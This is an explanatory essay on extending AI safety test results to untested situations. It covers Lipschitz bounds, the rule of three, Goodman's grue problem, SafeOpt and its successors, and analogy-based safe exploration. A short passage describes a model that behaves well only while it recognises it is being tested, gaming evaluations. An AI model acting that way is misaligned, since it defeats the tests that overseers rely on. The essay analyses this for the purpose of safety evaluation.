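# Similarity metrics for extending safety test results to untested situations

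## The inference from tested to untested situations

Developers test an AI system before they release it, but the tests cover only some of the situations it will meet later. They test a driving program on certain roads in certain weather, and a chatbot on a certain list of prompts. Anyone who concludes that the system will be safe elsewhere assumes that the new situations resemble the tested ones in the ways that matter for safety. A similarity metric is a rule for scoring that resemblance between two situations, environments or models. Researchers have built such metrics in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from trial, error and reward, and in the statistics of data that change over time. Regulators have begun to use looser versions to decide how far an old test result still applies.

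A *tested situation* is an input, state or environment in which someone has observed the system's behaviour. A *target situation* is an untested one about which someone wants a safety conclusion.

### The form of the argument

Suppose a hospital buys a robot that carries supplies along its corridors. The maker has tried it with certain loads at certain speeds, and it stopped in time whenever a person stepped out. The hospital wants to run it faster. The argument that it may do so goes like this:

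1. The robot was safe in situation A.
2. Situation B lies within some distance of A.
3. Safety cannot change faster than some rate per unit of distance.
4. So the robot is safe in B.

Premise 3 needs safety to be a quantity that can shrink by degrees. A plain pass can turn into a plain fail over an arbitrarily small step, and no finite rate covers a jump. For the robot, a natural quantity is the gap in metres between robot and person once the robot has stopped. Write $s(x)$ for that gap in situation $x$, and $d(A,B)$ for the distance between two situations. Premise 3 becomes

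$$|s(A)-s(B)| \le L\,d(A,B).$$

The number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how much $s$ can change per unit of distance. So $s(B)$ is at least $s(A)-L\,d(A,B)$, which is positive when $d(A,B)$ is less than $s(A)/L$. One passed test at $A$ is therefore enough to infer that every situation within that distance is safe.

Suppose the robot notices a person 1 metre ahead and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so that from a speed of $v$ metres per second it needs $v^2/4$ metres to stop. The maker doesn't know this formula. It tests at 0.5 and 1 metre per second and measures gaps of about 0.94 and 0.75 metres, so the gap shrank by 0.375 metres for each extra metre per second. If the maker uses that rate as $L$, the test at 1 metre per second implies that every speed below 3 metres per second is safe. But at nearly 3 metres per second the robot needs about 2.25 metres to stop,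 and it hits the person at any speed above 2 metres per second.

An engineer who knows the physics can choose a better $L$. The gap shrinks at a rate of $v/2$, which never exceeds 1.25 for speeds up to 2.5 metres per second. With $L=1.25$, the same test clears speeds below 1.6, which is correct but cautious, since the robot can cope with anything under 2. The engineer used the same two test results, plus a textbook fact about braking that two slow runs could not have supplied. Tests can refute a proposed $L$ if two results differ by more than it allows, but no finite number of tests can establish one, because the gap may fall steeply between the tested speeds or beyond them.

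The distance in premise 2 has the same problem, perhaps a worse one. The robot's runs differ in load as well as speed, so somebody must decide how many kilograms count for as much as one metre per second, and which other factors to leave out. If the distance uses only speed and load, a run in a dry corridor and a run in a freshly mopped one are at distance zero when their speeds and loads match. If the wet floor cuts the braking to 0.4 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1.25 metres to stop from 1 metre per second, and it fails in a situation at distance zero from one it passed. No value of $L$ can correct this. Mathematical distances are also symmetric (A is as far from B as B is from A), while safety arguments often hold in only one direction. A clean braking test with 40 kilograms aboard is decent evidence about braking with 20, but not the reverse.

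### What a metric can compare

The simplest things to compare are single situations, such as the robot at one speed with one load. SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning machines, compares single situations. It tries only settings close to ones there is already reason to think are safe.

Comparing single moments is not enough for a robot that acts over a whole shift. Researchers usually model such an agent with a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of the states that may follow each action in each state and, usually, a reward. The robot's state might consist of its position, speed and load, and the people in the corridor. It can speed up, brake or turn, with uncertain results because floors and people vary. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state. Two wards with the same layout but different flooring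 are two different MDPs, and a metric between them compares whole environments. This comparison is difficult because a small difference in grip can lead the same policy, step by step, into states that it never reached in the tests. Some theorists study whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one environment will still accept it in a similar one.

A metric can also compare mixes of situations. The robot's working day consists of many short runs, most with light loads and a few over wet floors, and the proportions make up a distribution. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use. Researchers who reweight self-driving test results to match new road conditions are correcting for one kind, covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome does not. The system can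 also change while the corridors stay the same. If the maker ships new software and wants to rely on last year's tests, it needs a comparison between models. An EU rule for models "similarly safe or safer" than a tested one depends on such a comparison.

Of these, distribution shift is arguably the most widely relevant. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that it causes many safety failures. Developers are unlikely to release a system that misbehaved in training, so misbehaviour in use probably comes from some difference between training and use. In one of Plaut's examples, neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Plaut allows for exceptions, including failures that occurred during training but were too rare for anyone to notice.

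Another of Plaut's examples shows why better training does not simply remove the problem. A robot learns to make coffee on a counter that holds only mugs and ingredients. When the robot is put to use, the counter also holds a vase. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data are consistent with all three. A metric that rates the two situations as nearly alike, because they differ by only one object, would extend the safety conclusion to the counter with the vase.

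### No failures in n tests

A metric between situations seems unnecessary in one case, when the tests are independent draws from the deployment distribution, the mix of situations that the system will meet after release. Independence means that no draw affects any other. The hospital would pick delivery jobs at random from the ones the robot is going to do. Running the robot down the same corridor a thousand times would be much closer to running one test.

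Let $p$ be the chance that the robot fails on a random job. The chance that $n$ independent jobs all go well is $(1-p)^n$. How large could $p$ be before a clean record became surprising? Take "surprising" to mean a chance below 5%. The boundary is

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -2.996.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and so $p\approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

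With $n=1{,}000$ the bound is 0.3% (0.299% without the approximations). The "95% confidence" means only that a robot with a failure rate of 0.3% or more would have less than a 5% chance of completing 1,000 random jobs without a failure. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%, since calculating that probability would require a prior assumption about the rate. Kaur (2026) does the reverse calculation for AI evaluations in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and finds that a tester needs 299 trials without a failure to have less than a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a system that fails 1% of the time.

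Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the resulting figure can overstate how common a side effect is, because it is an upper limit and not an estimate.

For a system in wide use, even the upper limit on the failure rate may be uncomfortably high. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures. At a rate just under 0.3%, a million deliveries would bring nearly 3,000 failures, and a thousand tests without a failure do not rule out that rate. Rarer harms are even harder to assess. Kaur calculates that 520 trials without a failure are 0.77 times as likely if the system fails once in 1,000 trials as if it fails once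 in 2,000, so they are hardly evidence for the lower rate.

The derivation also fixes $n$ in advance. A developer who hits a failure, changes nothing and starts counting again will eventually reach 1,000 clean runs at any failure rate below 100%. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, bound the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure not yet seen, and their bound holds no matter when the developer stops testing. Their basic version again assumes independent draws from a fixed deployment distribution, and an extension covers tests from a different distribution if the tester knows how the two differ. The method still depends on similarity, because someone has to judge whether a failure is of the same kind as an earlier one before counting it as new. One option Li and colleagues suggest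 is to use closeness in an embedding space, in which a model represents outputs as points.

The 0.3% bound may not hold when the mix of situations changes. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 test runs crossed wet floors, and 30% of runs in the hospital's new wing will. Ten runs without a failure bound the failure rate on wet floors at only about 26% (from the exact formula, since $3/n$ is rough for so small an $n$). Wet floors alone could then cause failures on nearly 8% of all runs in the new wing, about 26 times the original bound. If none of the 1,000 runs had crossed a wet floor, the tests would set no limit on the failure rate there.

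Kaur lists three requirements for moving from tests to deployment. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent those in use, and a pass must reflect a lasting property of the system rather than a learned ability to pass. The rule of three addresses the first requirement and assumes the other two. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, casts doubt on the third.

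### Why no metric is neutral

Nelson Goodman's "grue" example, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry, gives a reason to doubt that any similarity metric is right independently of people's judgement about what matters. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before some future time *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as they fit "all emeralds are green", yet the two hypotheses predict different colours for any emerald first examined after *t*.

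The form of the words does not settle whether to use "green" or "grue" for prediction, because which one mentions a date depends on which words a speaker takes as basic. Suppose a speaker grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, where "bleen" describes things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. That speaker has to define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise, so for that speaker "green" mentions the date and "grue" does not.

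In a safety version, a run is "sarmful" if it takes place before release and is safe, or takes place after release and is harmful. Every clean test is then a sarmful run. The hypothesis that all runs are sarmful is silly for a hospital robot, but it is close to the truth for a model that behaves well only while it recognises a test. That model's test record would look the same as the record of a model that is also safe after release.

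Goodman's solution was entrenchment. He preferred "green" to "grue" because people have used it in many more past predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this makes the choice depend on the language people happen to have used. Entrenchment also helps little with a new kind of machine, because nobody has a long history of predictions about it.

In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970), Goodman argued that calling two things similar means very little until someone specifies in what respect. In his example of luggage at an airport, an onlooker may group the bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and a passenger cares about who owns them and where they are going. Each would assign different distances between the same bags.

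If every respect counts equally, every pair of distinct situations is equally similar. Satosi Watanabe proved this in 1969 and named it the ugly duckling theorem. For example, the robot might face three situations: (a) 1 metre per second on a dry floor, (b) 1.1 on a dry floor, and (c) 2.5 on a wet floor. If every way of grouping them counts as a property, there are $2^3=8$ groups, from the empty one to all three. Situations a and b are both in two of the groups and both outside another two, so they agree on four of the eight. The same is true of a and c, and of b and c. With $n$ objects there are $2^n$ groups, and any two distinct objects agree on half of them. By this count, a is as similar to c as it is to b. To rank b as more similar to a than c is, someone has to give "dry floor" more weight than "either a or c".

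Similarity can still be defined exactly. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky defined it as a score that rises with the features two things share and falls with the features only one of them has, using weights that can vary with context. But his definition doesn't specify the weights, and in a safety argument they determine whether an untested situation counts as similar enough to a tested one.

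### Background knowledge as a source of the weights

W. V. Quine thought that science could supply them. In his essay "Natural Kinds", excerpted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he says that people's raw sense of similarity is presumably a product of natural selection and is good enough for simple predictions. As theories develop, it is replaced by a standard on which things are alike to the degree that they are interchangeable in the workings of nature as science describes them. On this view, "green" is preferable to "grue" because it picks out a natural kind.

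Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, agrees that knowledge of the world settles such cases but denies that any general rule about natural kinds can do so, since nobody has a universal account of what they are. Norton compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. Only the first is a good inference. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have uniform physical properties (sulphur is an exception, since it has forms with different melting points), while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton holds that every sound induction rests on a local fact, as the bismuth inference rests on a fact about elements.

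The braking formula plays this role for the robot. The engineer can use it to calculate $L$ and to see that speed and grip matter but the colour of the casing doesn't. Nobody yet has a comparable law for how a chatbot's behaviour varies with its prompt, so for now a thousand conversations without a failure are weak evidence about untested prompts, closer to the wax example than to the bismuth one.

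*For Universal Rules, Against Induction* (2022) objects that any good local induction of Norton's relies on general principles after all, and that those principles also need support, which brings back the old problem of why past experience should be a guide to anything. This is a serious objection to a philosophical solution to the problem of induction. It matters less to an engineer, who needs the braking law to be better supported than the conclusion drawn from it, which it is.

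*The Facts of the Matter* (2022) raises an objection that matters more for safety. It argues that the main disputes about induction depend on judgements about its proper standards and aims, which no facts about the case can settle. Physics determines how fast the robot's gap shrinks with speed, but people must judge whether a gap of 10 centimetres is enough and whether a 5% chance of clearing a bad robot is tolerable. The company that sells the robot may well judge differently from a patient in the corridor.

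## SafeOpt: treating settings near a safe one as safe

Anyone who uses SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning a machine or a medical treatment by trial and error, has to make two such judgements before the first trial: what score counts as safe, and how large a chance of an unsafe trial is tolerable. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the algorithm with the example of people recovering from spinal cord injuries. Physicians can stimulate the spinal cord through implanted electrodes in many patterns, some of which help with rehabilitation and some of which cause pain. They can't try every pattern to find the best one, because even one painful trial harms the patient. SafeOpt starts from patterns already known to be safe and works outwards to similar ones.

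### How it chooses the next trial

The true score of setting $x$ is $f(x)$, and the safety threshold is $h$. Every setting tried must have $f(x)\ge h$, but the user doesn't know $f$, and each trial gives only a noisy measurement of $f(x)$.

1. The user supplies an initial safe set $S_0$, containing at least one setting that is known to be safe.
2. A statistical model called a Gaussian process turns the measurements so far into an estimate $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every setting, tried or untried. The algorithm draws a band from $\mu(x)-\beta\sigma(x)$ to $\mu(x)+\beta\sigma(x)$. Call its lower edge $\ell(x)$ and its upper edge $u(x)$. The confidence factor $\beta$ sets how wide the band is.
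3. The algorithm adds a setting $x'$ to the safe set if some $x$ already in the set satisfies $\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant.
4. Within the safe set, it picks out the settings that might be the best and the settings whose trial might enlarge the set. Of these it tries the one with the widest band, and returns to step 2.

Suppose the threshold is 0, the lower edge at a tested setting is 0.6, and $L=0.5$. The rule certifies every setting within distance 1.2, since $0.6-0.5\times1.2=0$. If a trial at distance 1.0 then gives a lower edge of 0.5, the rule certifies another 1.0 beyond that, and the safe set reaches a distance of 2.0 from the first setting. It stops growing where the scores come close to the threshold. SafeOpt may never reach a better region on the far side of an unsafe strip, and Sui and colleagues guarantee only a setting close to the best one that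 the algorithm can reach safely.

Suppose that the true $L$ is 1. The setting at distance 1.0 may score $0.6-1.0=-0.4$, although the algorithm has calculated that it scores at least 0.1. With the right $L$, the algorithm would have certified settings only up to distance 0.6. It is likely to try some of the wrongly certified settings, because early in a run it tends to pick trials at the margin of the safe set, where the bands are typically widest.

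Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial in the run is safe, where $\delta$ is the chance of failure the user chooses to tolerate. The proof requires a correct $L$, noise within known limits, and a $\beta$ calculated from a formula that includes a second measure of how smooth $f$ is.

### What the kernel assumes

The Gaussian process needs a *kernel*, a function $k(x,x')$ that gives the covariance between the scores at two settings before any trial has taken place. It is a similarity metric: if $k$ is high, a good score at $x$ is evidence of a good score at $x'$. Most kernels in this work depend only on the distance between the settings divided by a *length scale*, which the user chooses. One common choice, a Matérn kernel, is

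$$k(x,x')=\kappa^2\left(1+\sqrt3\,r\right)e^{-\sqrt3\,r},$$

where $r$ is the distance in length scales and $\kappa$ is the typical size of a score. Two settings one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.48, and at two length scales it is 0.14. Suppose the model starts from an estimate of zero everywhere and one trial then measures a score exactly. One length scale away, the new estimate is 48% of that score, and the standard deviation is still 88% of what it was at the start. So a single trial is weak evidence even at that distance. Doubling the length scale doubles the range over which a trial counts, whether or not the machine is really that smooth.

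A kernel of this kind also treats a given step the same everywhere. Moving a control by 0.1 counts as an equally large change near the edge of the safe region and in the middle, which is a strong assumption for a machine that may fail suddenly.

Similarity can be based on people's ratings instead of physical distance. In one test, Sui and colleagues used SafeOpt to recommend films while trying to avoid any that the viewer would rate below average. Their kernel compared films by features calculated from other viewers' ratings, so two films counted as similar if the same people tended to like both. SafeOpt very rarely recommended a film below the threshold.

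The algorithm therefore relies on similarity twice, in the kernel and in $L$ with its distance. Sui and colleagues point out that a user can drop $L$ and certify any setting for which the lower edge of its own band is above the threshold, in which case certification depends entirely on the band.

### Drones and rovers

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, took that option when they tuned the controller of a small quadrotor drone. They found it hard to define a suitable $L$ and thought a kernel was more intuitive to specify. The drone had to move one metre, and the algorithm adjusted two numbers that determine how hard the controller corrects errors in position and speed. Both could range from $-0.6$ to 0.1. Before the first flight, the researchers set the length scale to 0.05 because they expected a change of 0.05 to 0.1 to make a large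 difference. They set the confidence factor to 2. In 30 flights, the algorithm never tried a setting that performed below the threshold.

The threshold in those flights limited how much worse a new controller could perform than the starting one. When Berkenkamp and colleagues used a similar limit with a more sophisticated controller, the drone crashed badly and they stopped the experiment. Settings that moved the drone quickly to its target scored well, but they also amplified measurement errors. A different length scale might have delayed the crash, but the underlying problem was that the score didn't measure what could go wrong. The researchers then added a limit on how fast the drone could rotate, and the algorithm stayed within it.

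They also faced the hospital's question of whether a machine that is safe at one speed is safe at a higher one. They had tuned the drone to fly a circle at 1 metre per second, and they added a second kernel to measure how similar two speeds are. Two trials now counted as similar only if both their settings and their speeds were close. The algorithm raised the speed to the highest value at which the model still classed at least one setting as safe, collected data there, and repeated this until the drone reached 1.8 metres per second. Unlike the robot's maker, who extrapolated from two slow runs, they tested each higher speed before going faster.

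A robot that moves through a series of states needs a safe way out of each state as well as a safe score for it. A rover could drive down into a pit with a safe floor and be unable to leave. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended SafeOpt to this case. Their algorithm visits a new state only if the state passes the rule in step 3 and the rover can reach it from the safe set and return through states that also pass. They demonstrated it with a rover on digital models of terrain. The algorithm can be uncertain about whether a slope is safe, but it has to know in advance where each action leads.

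### A test of the guarantee

Sui and colleagues' formula for the confidence factor is very conservative. With a kernel variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and a 1% tolerated chance of failure, the factor is about 260 at the first trial. A band extending that many standard deviations either side of the estimate is far too wide to certify any new setting as safe. Users of SafeOpt have therefore substituted a small fixed number, which the proof of safety doesn't cover. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, list published work with factors of 2, 3 and 4, and say that every implementation they know of used some such shortcut.

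To test whether this matters in practice, they generated 100 random functions from a known kernel, so they knew the true score of every setting. For each function, they set the threshold slightly below the average score, which made some settings safe and others unsafe. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with fresh noise each time. They gave it a valid $L$ by finding the steepest slope of the true function on a fine grid and adding 10%.

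With the factor fixed at 2, SafeOpt broke the safety limit in 2,862 of the 10,000 runs on the function where it did worst. The average over all 100 functions was 3.95%. The worst case is the fairer test of the guarantee, which is supposed to hold for any function that meets the assumptions. An engineer has one machine and doesn't know which of the 100 functions it resembles. Since $L$ was valid, the failures came from the band. Its lower edge was too high at some settings, so step 3 extended the safe set too far.

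The correct factor depends on the *norm* of the function, a number that measures how sharply the function varies relative to the kernel. For example, if the kernel has variance 1 and a function scores 1 at one setting and $-1$ at another, the norm must be at least 2 when the kernel correlation between the settings is 0.5, and at least about 4.5 when it is 0.9. A large norm means that scores can differ a lot even between settings with a high correlation.

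Fiedler and colleagues used a newer, less cautious formula, which sets the confidence factor to the norm plus a term that depends on the noise and the data. Their functions had a norm of 10, so the factor had to exceed 10, and a fixed value of 2 was far too small. They then ran SafeOpt with the new formula, giving it the true norm in some runs and a wrong one in others.

| Version | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
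|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Norm guessed as 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| True norm of 10 | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| Norm guessed as 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz-only version | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

Final performance is how far the chosen setting scored above the threshold, as a share of the maximum possible. With the true norm, no runs were unsafe, which supports the theory. But 30% of the runs never got started, and a guess of twice the true norm raised that to 68%. A guess of a quarter of the true norm caused violations in 13% of runs on the worst function, although the user had asked for no more than 1%.

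So a user needs a fairly accurate figure for the norm, but nobody seems to know how to get one. Mathematicians can describe the norm in several ways, for instance as a kind of energy that is high for functions that oscillate quickly. Fiedler and colleagues examined these descriptions and found none that would let an engineer derive a figure from realistic knowledge about a machine. Choosing a very high figure to be safe doesn't work either, partly because the algorithm gets stuck and partly because the user can't tell what counts as very high.

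### Relying on the slope alone

Fiedler and colleagues' own algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), takes the Gaussian process out of the safety rule. The user supplies $L$ and a number $E$ that the measurement error never exceeds. After measuring a score $y$ at setting $x$, the algorithm certifies $x'$ if

$$y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ge h.$$

The proof is that the true score at $x$ is at least $y-E$ and can fall by at most $L\,d(x,x')$ between $x$ and $x'$. If a trial measures 0.7 and the error is never above 0.1, the true score is at least 0.6, so with $L=0.5$ and a threshold of 0 the certified distance is again 1.2. The guarantee is certain if $L$ and $E$ are correct. The Gaussian process still chooses which certified setting to try next, so a bad kernel or a confidence factor of 2 can waste trials but can't cause an unsafe one.

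LoSBO had no unsafe runs and the best final performance in the comparison. Its safety record there adds little to the proof, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated $L$ from the true function, which no real user could do. The experiment does show that the simpler rule need not be more conservative. They have not proved that LoSBO explores everything it safely could, and they suspect that in odd cases it doesn't.

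An engineer is more likely to have an opinion about $L$ than about a norm, since $L$ is a limit on how fast the score changes. But $L$ is hard to measure, because finding how steeply the score falls between two settings requires trying both, and both must be safe. The slope that matters most runs from the last safe setting to the first unsafe one, which nobody is allowed to try. For this reason Fiedler and colleagues rule out estimating $L$ from trials when no failure is acceptable.

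The slope at the edge can also be quite different from the slopes inside. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a number $a$ at every step. With $a=0.9999$ the state shrinks toward zero, and with $a=1.0001$ it grows exponentially. A tester who tried only values well below 1 could easily repeat the robot maker's mistake.

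### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues nevertheless try to learn smoothness during the run. They estimate the norm, and they use it in place of $L$ as well, because

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\|f\|\,d_k(x,x'),\qquad d_k(x,x')^2=k(x,x)+k(x',x')-2k(x,x').$$

Here $\|f\|$ is the norm of $f$ and $d_k$ is a distance calculated from the kernel. The norm is thus a Lipschitz constant with respect to $d_k$, so the user no longer has to define similarity in two separate ways.

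After each trial, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions, each a sum of many kernel-shaped bumps and fitted to the scores measured so far. It calculates their norms, discards a limited number of the largest, and uses the largest remaining norm as its estimate of the real function's norm. A neural network can raise this estimate, but the proof doesn't rely on the network. As measurements accumulate, the random functions can differ less from the real one, so the estimate gets tighter.

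This works only if the norm of the real function and the norms of the random ones are independent draws from the same probability distribution. That is a strong assumption, because the real function is a fixed fact about a machine and was not drawn from the researchers' random generator. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that they are making a prior assumption about the function. They argue that SafeOpt's known norm bound is a prior assumption too, and that theirs can at least be adjusted to data. This seems right, but their method would still treat the function as smooth if it had a sharp drop that no trial had come near.

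The guarantee is also weaker than the original. With the values they chose, they can be 99% confident that a run is safe throughout with probability at least $0.9\times0.99$, or about 89%.

The estimate was too low for two of the 200 artificial functions tested, well within what the theory allows. Because those functions were random sums of kernel bumps, this check tested the calculation better than it tested the assumption. The experiments on simulated robots are more persuasive. SafeOpt with a low guess at the norm often broke the safety limit, in one case by crashing a lunar lander, and with a high guess it mostly explored very little or stopped early. The new method stayed safe and improved the score in all six simulations. It also tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 trials, all of them safe.

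Later work has mostly kept the old assumptions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) takes the norm as known. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known bound on the norm of the difference between the real system and a model that the user already has, which at least lets the user apply engineering knowledge. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves safety for each trial but not for a whole run, and a 1% chance of failure per trial can add up to as much as 30% over 30 trials. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) continues the work on estimating the norm from samples. A review from September 2026, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, still lists a known or estimated norm bound and the correct kernel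 among the requirements for SafeOpt's guarantees. It adds that finding a bound on $L$ "is not trivial", though researchers have used the Lipschitz-only approach to tune a car's steering control.

### Who supplies the kernel, the length scale and L

The person running the experiment chooses the kernel's length scales or the Lipschitz constant $L$, and the theory gives little help with the choice. For their drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues chose length scales based on their sense of how the controller behaves. They deliberately kept them fixed during the flights, since refitting a kernel to data the algorithm selected can leave the true function outside the confidence band. Tokmak and colleagues used a length scale of 0.1 for most of their experiments and 0.2 for the real pendulum. The choice was easier in tests on artificial functions. Fiedler and colleagues could get $L$ directly from the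 true function, and Sui and colleagues estimated it from random functions drawn from the same Gaussian process that had produced the test cases.

For the spinal cord application, Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recordings from injured rats. They fitted the kernel to data from 351 stimulations with 126 different electrode configurations. These stimulations had already been carried out without using SafeOpt to choose them.

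## Learning about a dangerous action from a safe counterpart

SafeOpt and its descendants extend a safety conclusion from each safe setting to its neighbours. That doesn't help when a dangerous action has no safe neighbour. A tightrope walker who wants to cross between two tall buildings can't start at half height, because there is no rope there. But the walker can practise on a similar rope a few feet off the ground, where a fall does little harm. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) uses this example to introduce Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), a reinforcement learning algorithm that takes safe actions to learn about dangerous ones.

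The agent acts in an MDP and knows which states are unsafe, but not how likely its actions are to lead to them. This problem is harder than the rover's, since the rover had to know in advance where each action would lead.

### What the designer supplies

The pair $(s,a)$ stands for a step on the high rope, and $(\tilde s,\tilde a)$ stands for the same step on the practice rope. The probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$ is $T(s,a,s')$.

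The first is an analogy map $\alpha$, which takes each possible next state on the high rope to its counterpart on the practice rope. "One pace further along the high rope" goes to "one pace further along the practice rope", and "falling from the high rope" goes to "falling from the practice rope". The second is a number $\Delta$, an upper limit on the total difference between the two actions' outcome probabilities:

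$$\sum_{s'}\bigl|T(s,a,s')-T(\tilde s,\tilde a,\alpha(s,a,s',\tilde s,\tilde a))\bigr|\le\Delta\bigl((s,a),(\tilde s,\tilde a)\bigr).$$

The sum runs over every next state. At $\Delta=0$ the two steps have the same chance of reaching each next state, and at $\Delta=2$, the largest possible total, you learn nothing about one step from practicing the other. If a step has only two outcomes, staying on or falling, any difference in the chance of falling is counted twice, once for each outcome, so the two chances of falling can differ by at most $\Delta/2$.

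An ordinary distance would place the two ropes very far apart because height is part of the walker's position. Under a kernel like SafeOpt's, practice on one rope would therefore provide almost no evidence about the other. With an analogy, $\Delta$ can still be zero. Closeness doesn't guarantee a small $\Delta$ either, as with the hospital robot's dry and wet corridors.

The inequality also does not depend on how bad each outcome is. A fall from a few feet and a fall from a tall building count as counterparts, though one causes a bruise and the other is fatal. The agent can therefore learn the probability of the fatal outcome by observing the harmless one, which is the reason for using analogies.

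The matched actions don't have to be the same. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) contrasts classical bisimulation, which tests whether each action has the same effect in two states, with maps based on symmetry, in which different actions can play the same role. If two hospital wards are mirror images, the delivery robot's left turn in one corresponds to a right turn in the other. ASE also allows this because it compares state-action pairs.

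### How ASE enlarges the safe set

The agent starts with an initial safe set of state-action pairs that the designer already knows to be safe. For the walker, this includes moving on the ground and stepping along the practice rope. ASE adds a new pair only if the enlarged set passes two checks.

The set has to be *closed*, meaning that every state a pair in the set could lead to must have at least one action in the set. Otherwise the agent could take a harmless step and then have only dangerous actions available. A first step onto the high rope may be safe, but it doesn't belong in the set unless the walker also has a safe action to take next.

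The agent also needs a way back, as in the rover algorithm, so that it can return to the practice rope or go on to the goal.

Both checks require the agent to know which next states are possible. The agent records what happens when it practises and calculates a confidence interval for the outcome probabilities. It then carries the interval over to the counterpart action, relabels the outcomes with $\alpha$, and widens the interval to allow for $\Delta$.

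No finite amount of practice can show that a fall has a probability of exactly zero. The proof therefore assumes that every possible outcome has a probability of at least $\tau$, a known value. Once the agent has shown that a fall is less likely than $\tau$, it can treat the fall as impossible. This is a strong assumption that may be natural for a board game but is odd for a rope.

Practising everything would take too long, so ASE lets the goal decide what to practise. Roderick and colleagues describe a loop:

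1. The agent plans a route to the goal using an optimistic method called model-based interval estimation (MBIE), which gives each uncertain probability the most favourable value that the data allow.
2. It looks for actions on this route that aren't yet in the safe set, and practises inside the safe set to learn whether they are safe.
3. If some turn out to be unsafe, it plans a new route and goes back to step 2.
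4. Once every action on the route is in the safe set, it follows the route.

A walker whose plan is to walk straight across would practise forward steps and leave out somersaults.

### Carrying a fall probability to the high rope

Suppose the floor $\tau$ is 1% and the walker takes 1,000 practice steps without falling. By the rule of three, the chance of a fall per practice step is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. ASE's own intervals are wider because they must hold for many actions throughout training.

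With $\Delta=0$, the same 0.3% limit applies to the high rope. That limit is below the floor, so the agent concludes that a fall is impossible and may add the step to the safe set.

With $\Delta=0.1$, the chance of a fall on the high rope could be higher by 0.05, which raises the limit to 5.3%. The agent therefore doesn't add the step. More practice can't change this, because the limit would still be 5% even if the walker learned that a fall from the practice rope never happens. For the agent to add the step in this example, $\Delta$ must be below 0.02, which is a demanding standard for two ropes in different places.

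Suppose the practice rope is in a sheltered yard and the designer sets $\Delta=0$ without considering the wind between the buildings. In that wind, the real chance of a fall is 4% per step. ASE gets the same practice data, calculates the same 0.3%, and judges the high rope safe. Over a crossing of 50 steps, the chance of at least one fall is $1-0.96^{50}$, or about 87%. With a correct $\Delta$, which is close to 0.08, the agent would have stayed on the ground.

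### The guarantee and the tests

The main theorem has a safety half and a performance half. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never takes an unsafe action during the whole of training, and the number of steps on which it behaves noticeably worse than the optimum is at most of the order of

$$H\,m\,|S|\,|A|\,\frac{1}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}\ln\frac{1}{\delta},\qquad m\approx\frac{|S|}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{|S||A|}{\epsilon}.$$

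Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\epsilon$ is the smallest shortfall from the optimum that counts as noticeable. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. $H$ is the communication time, roughly how long the agent needs to get from one state to another, and $m$ reflects how much data it needs on each action.

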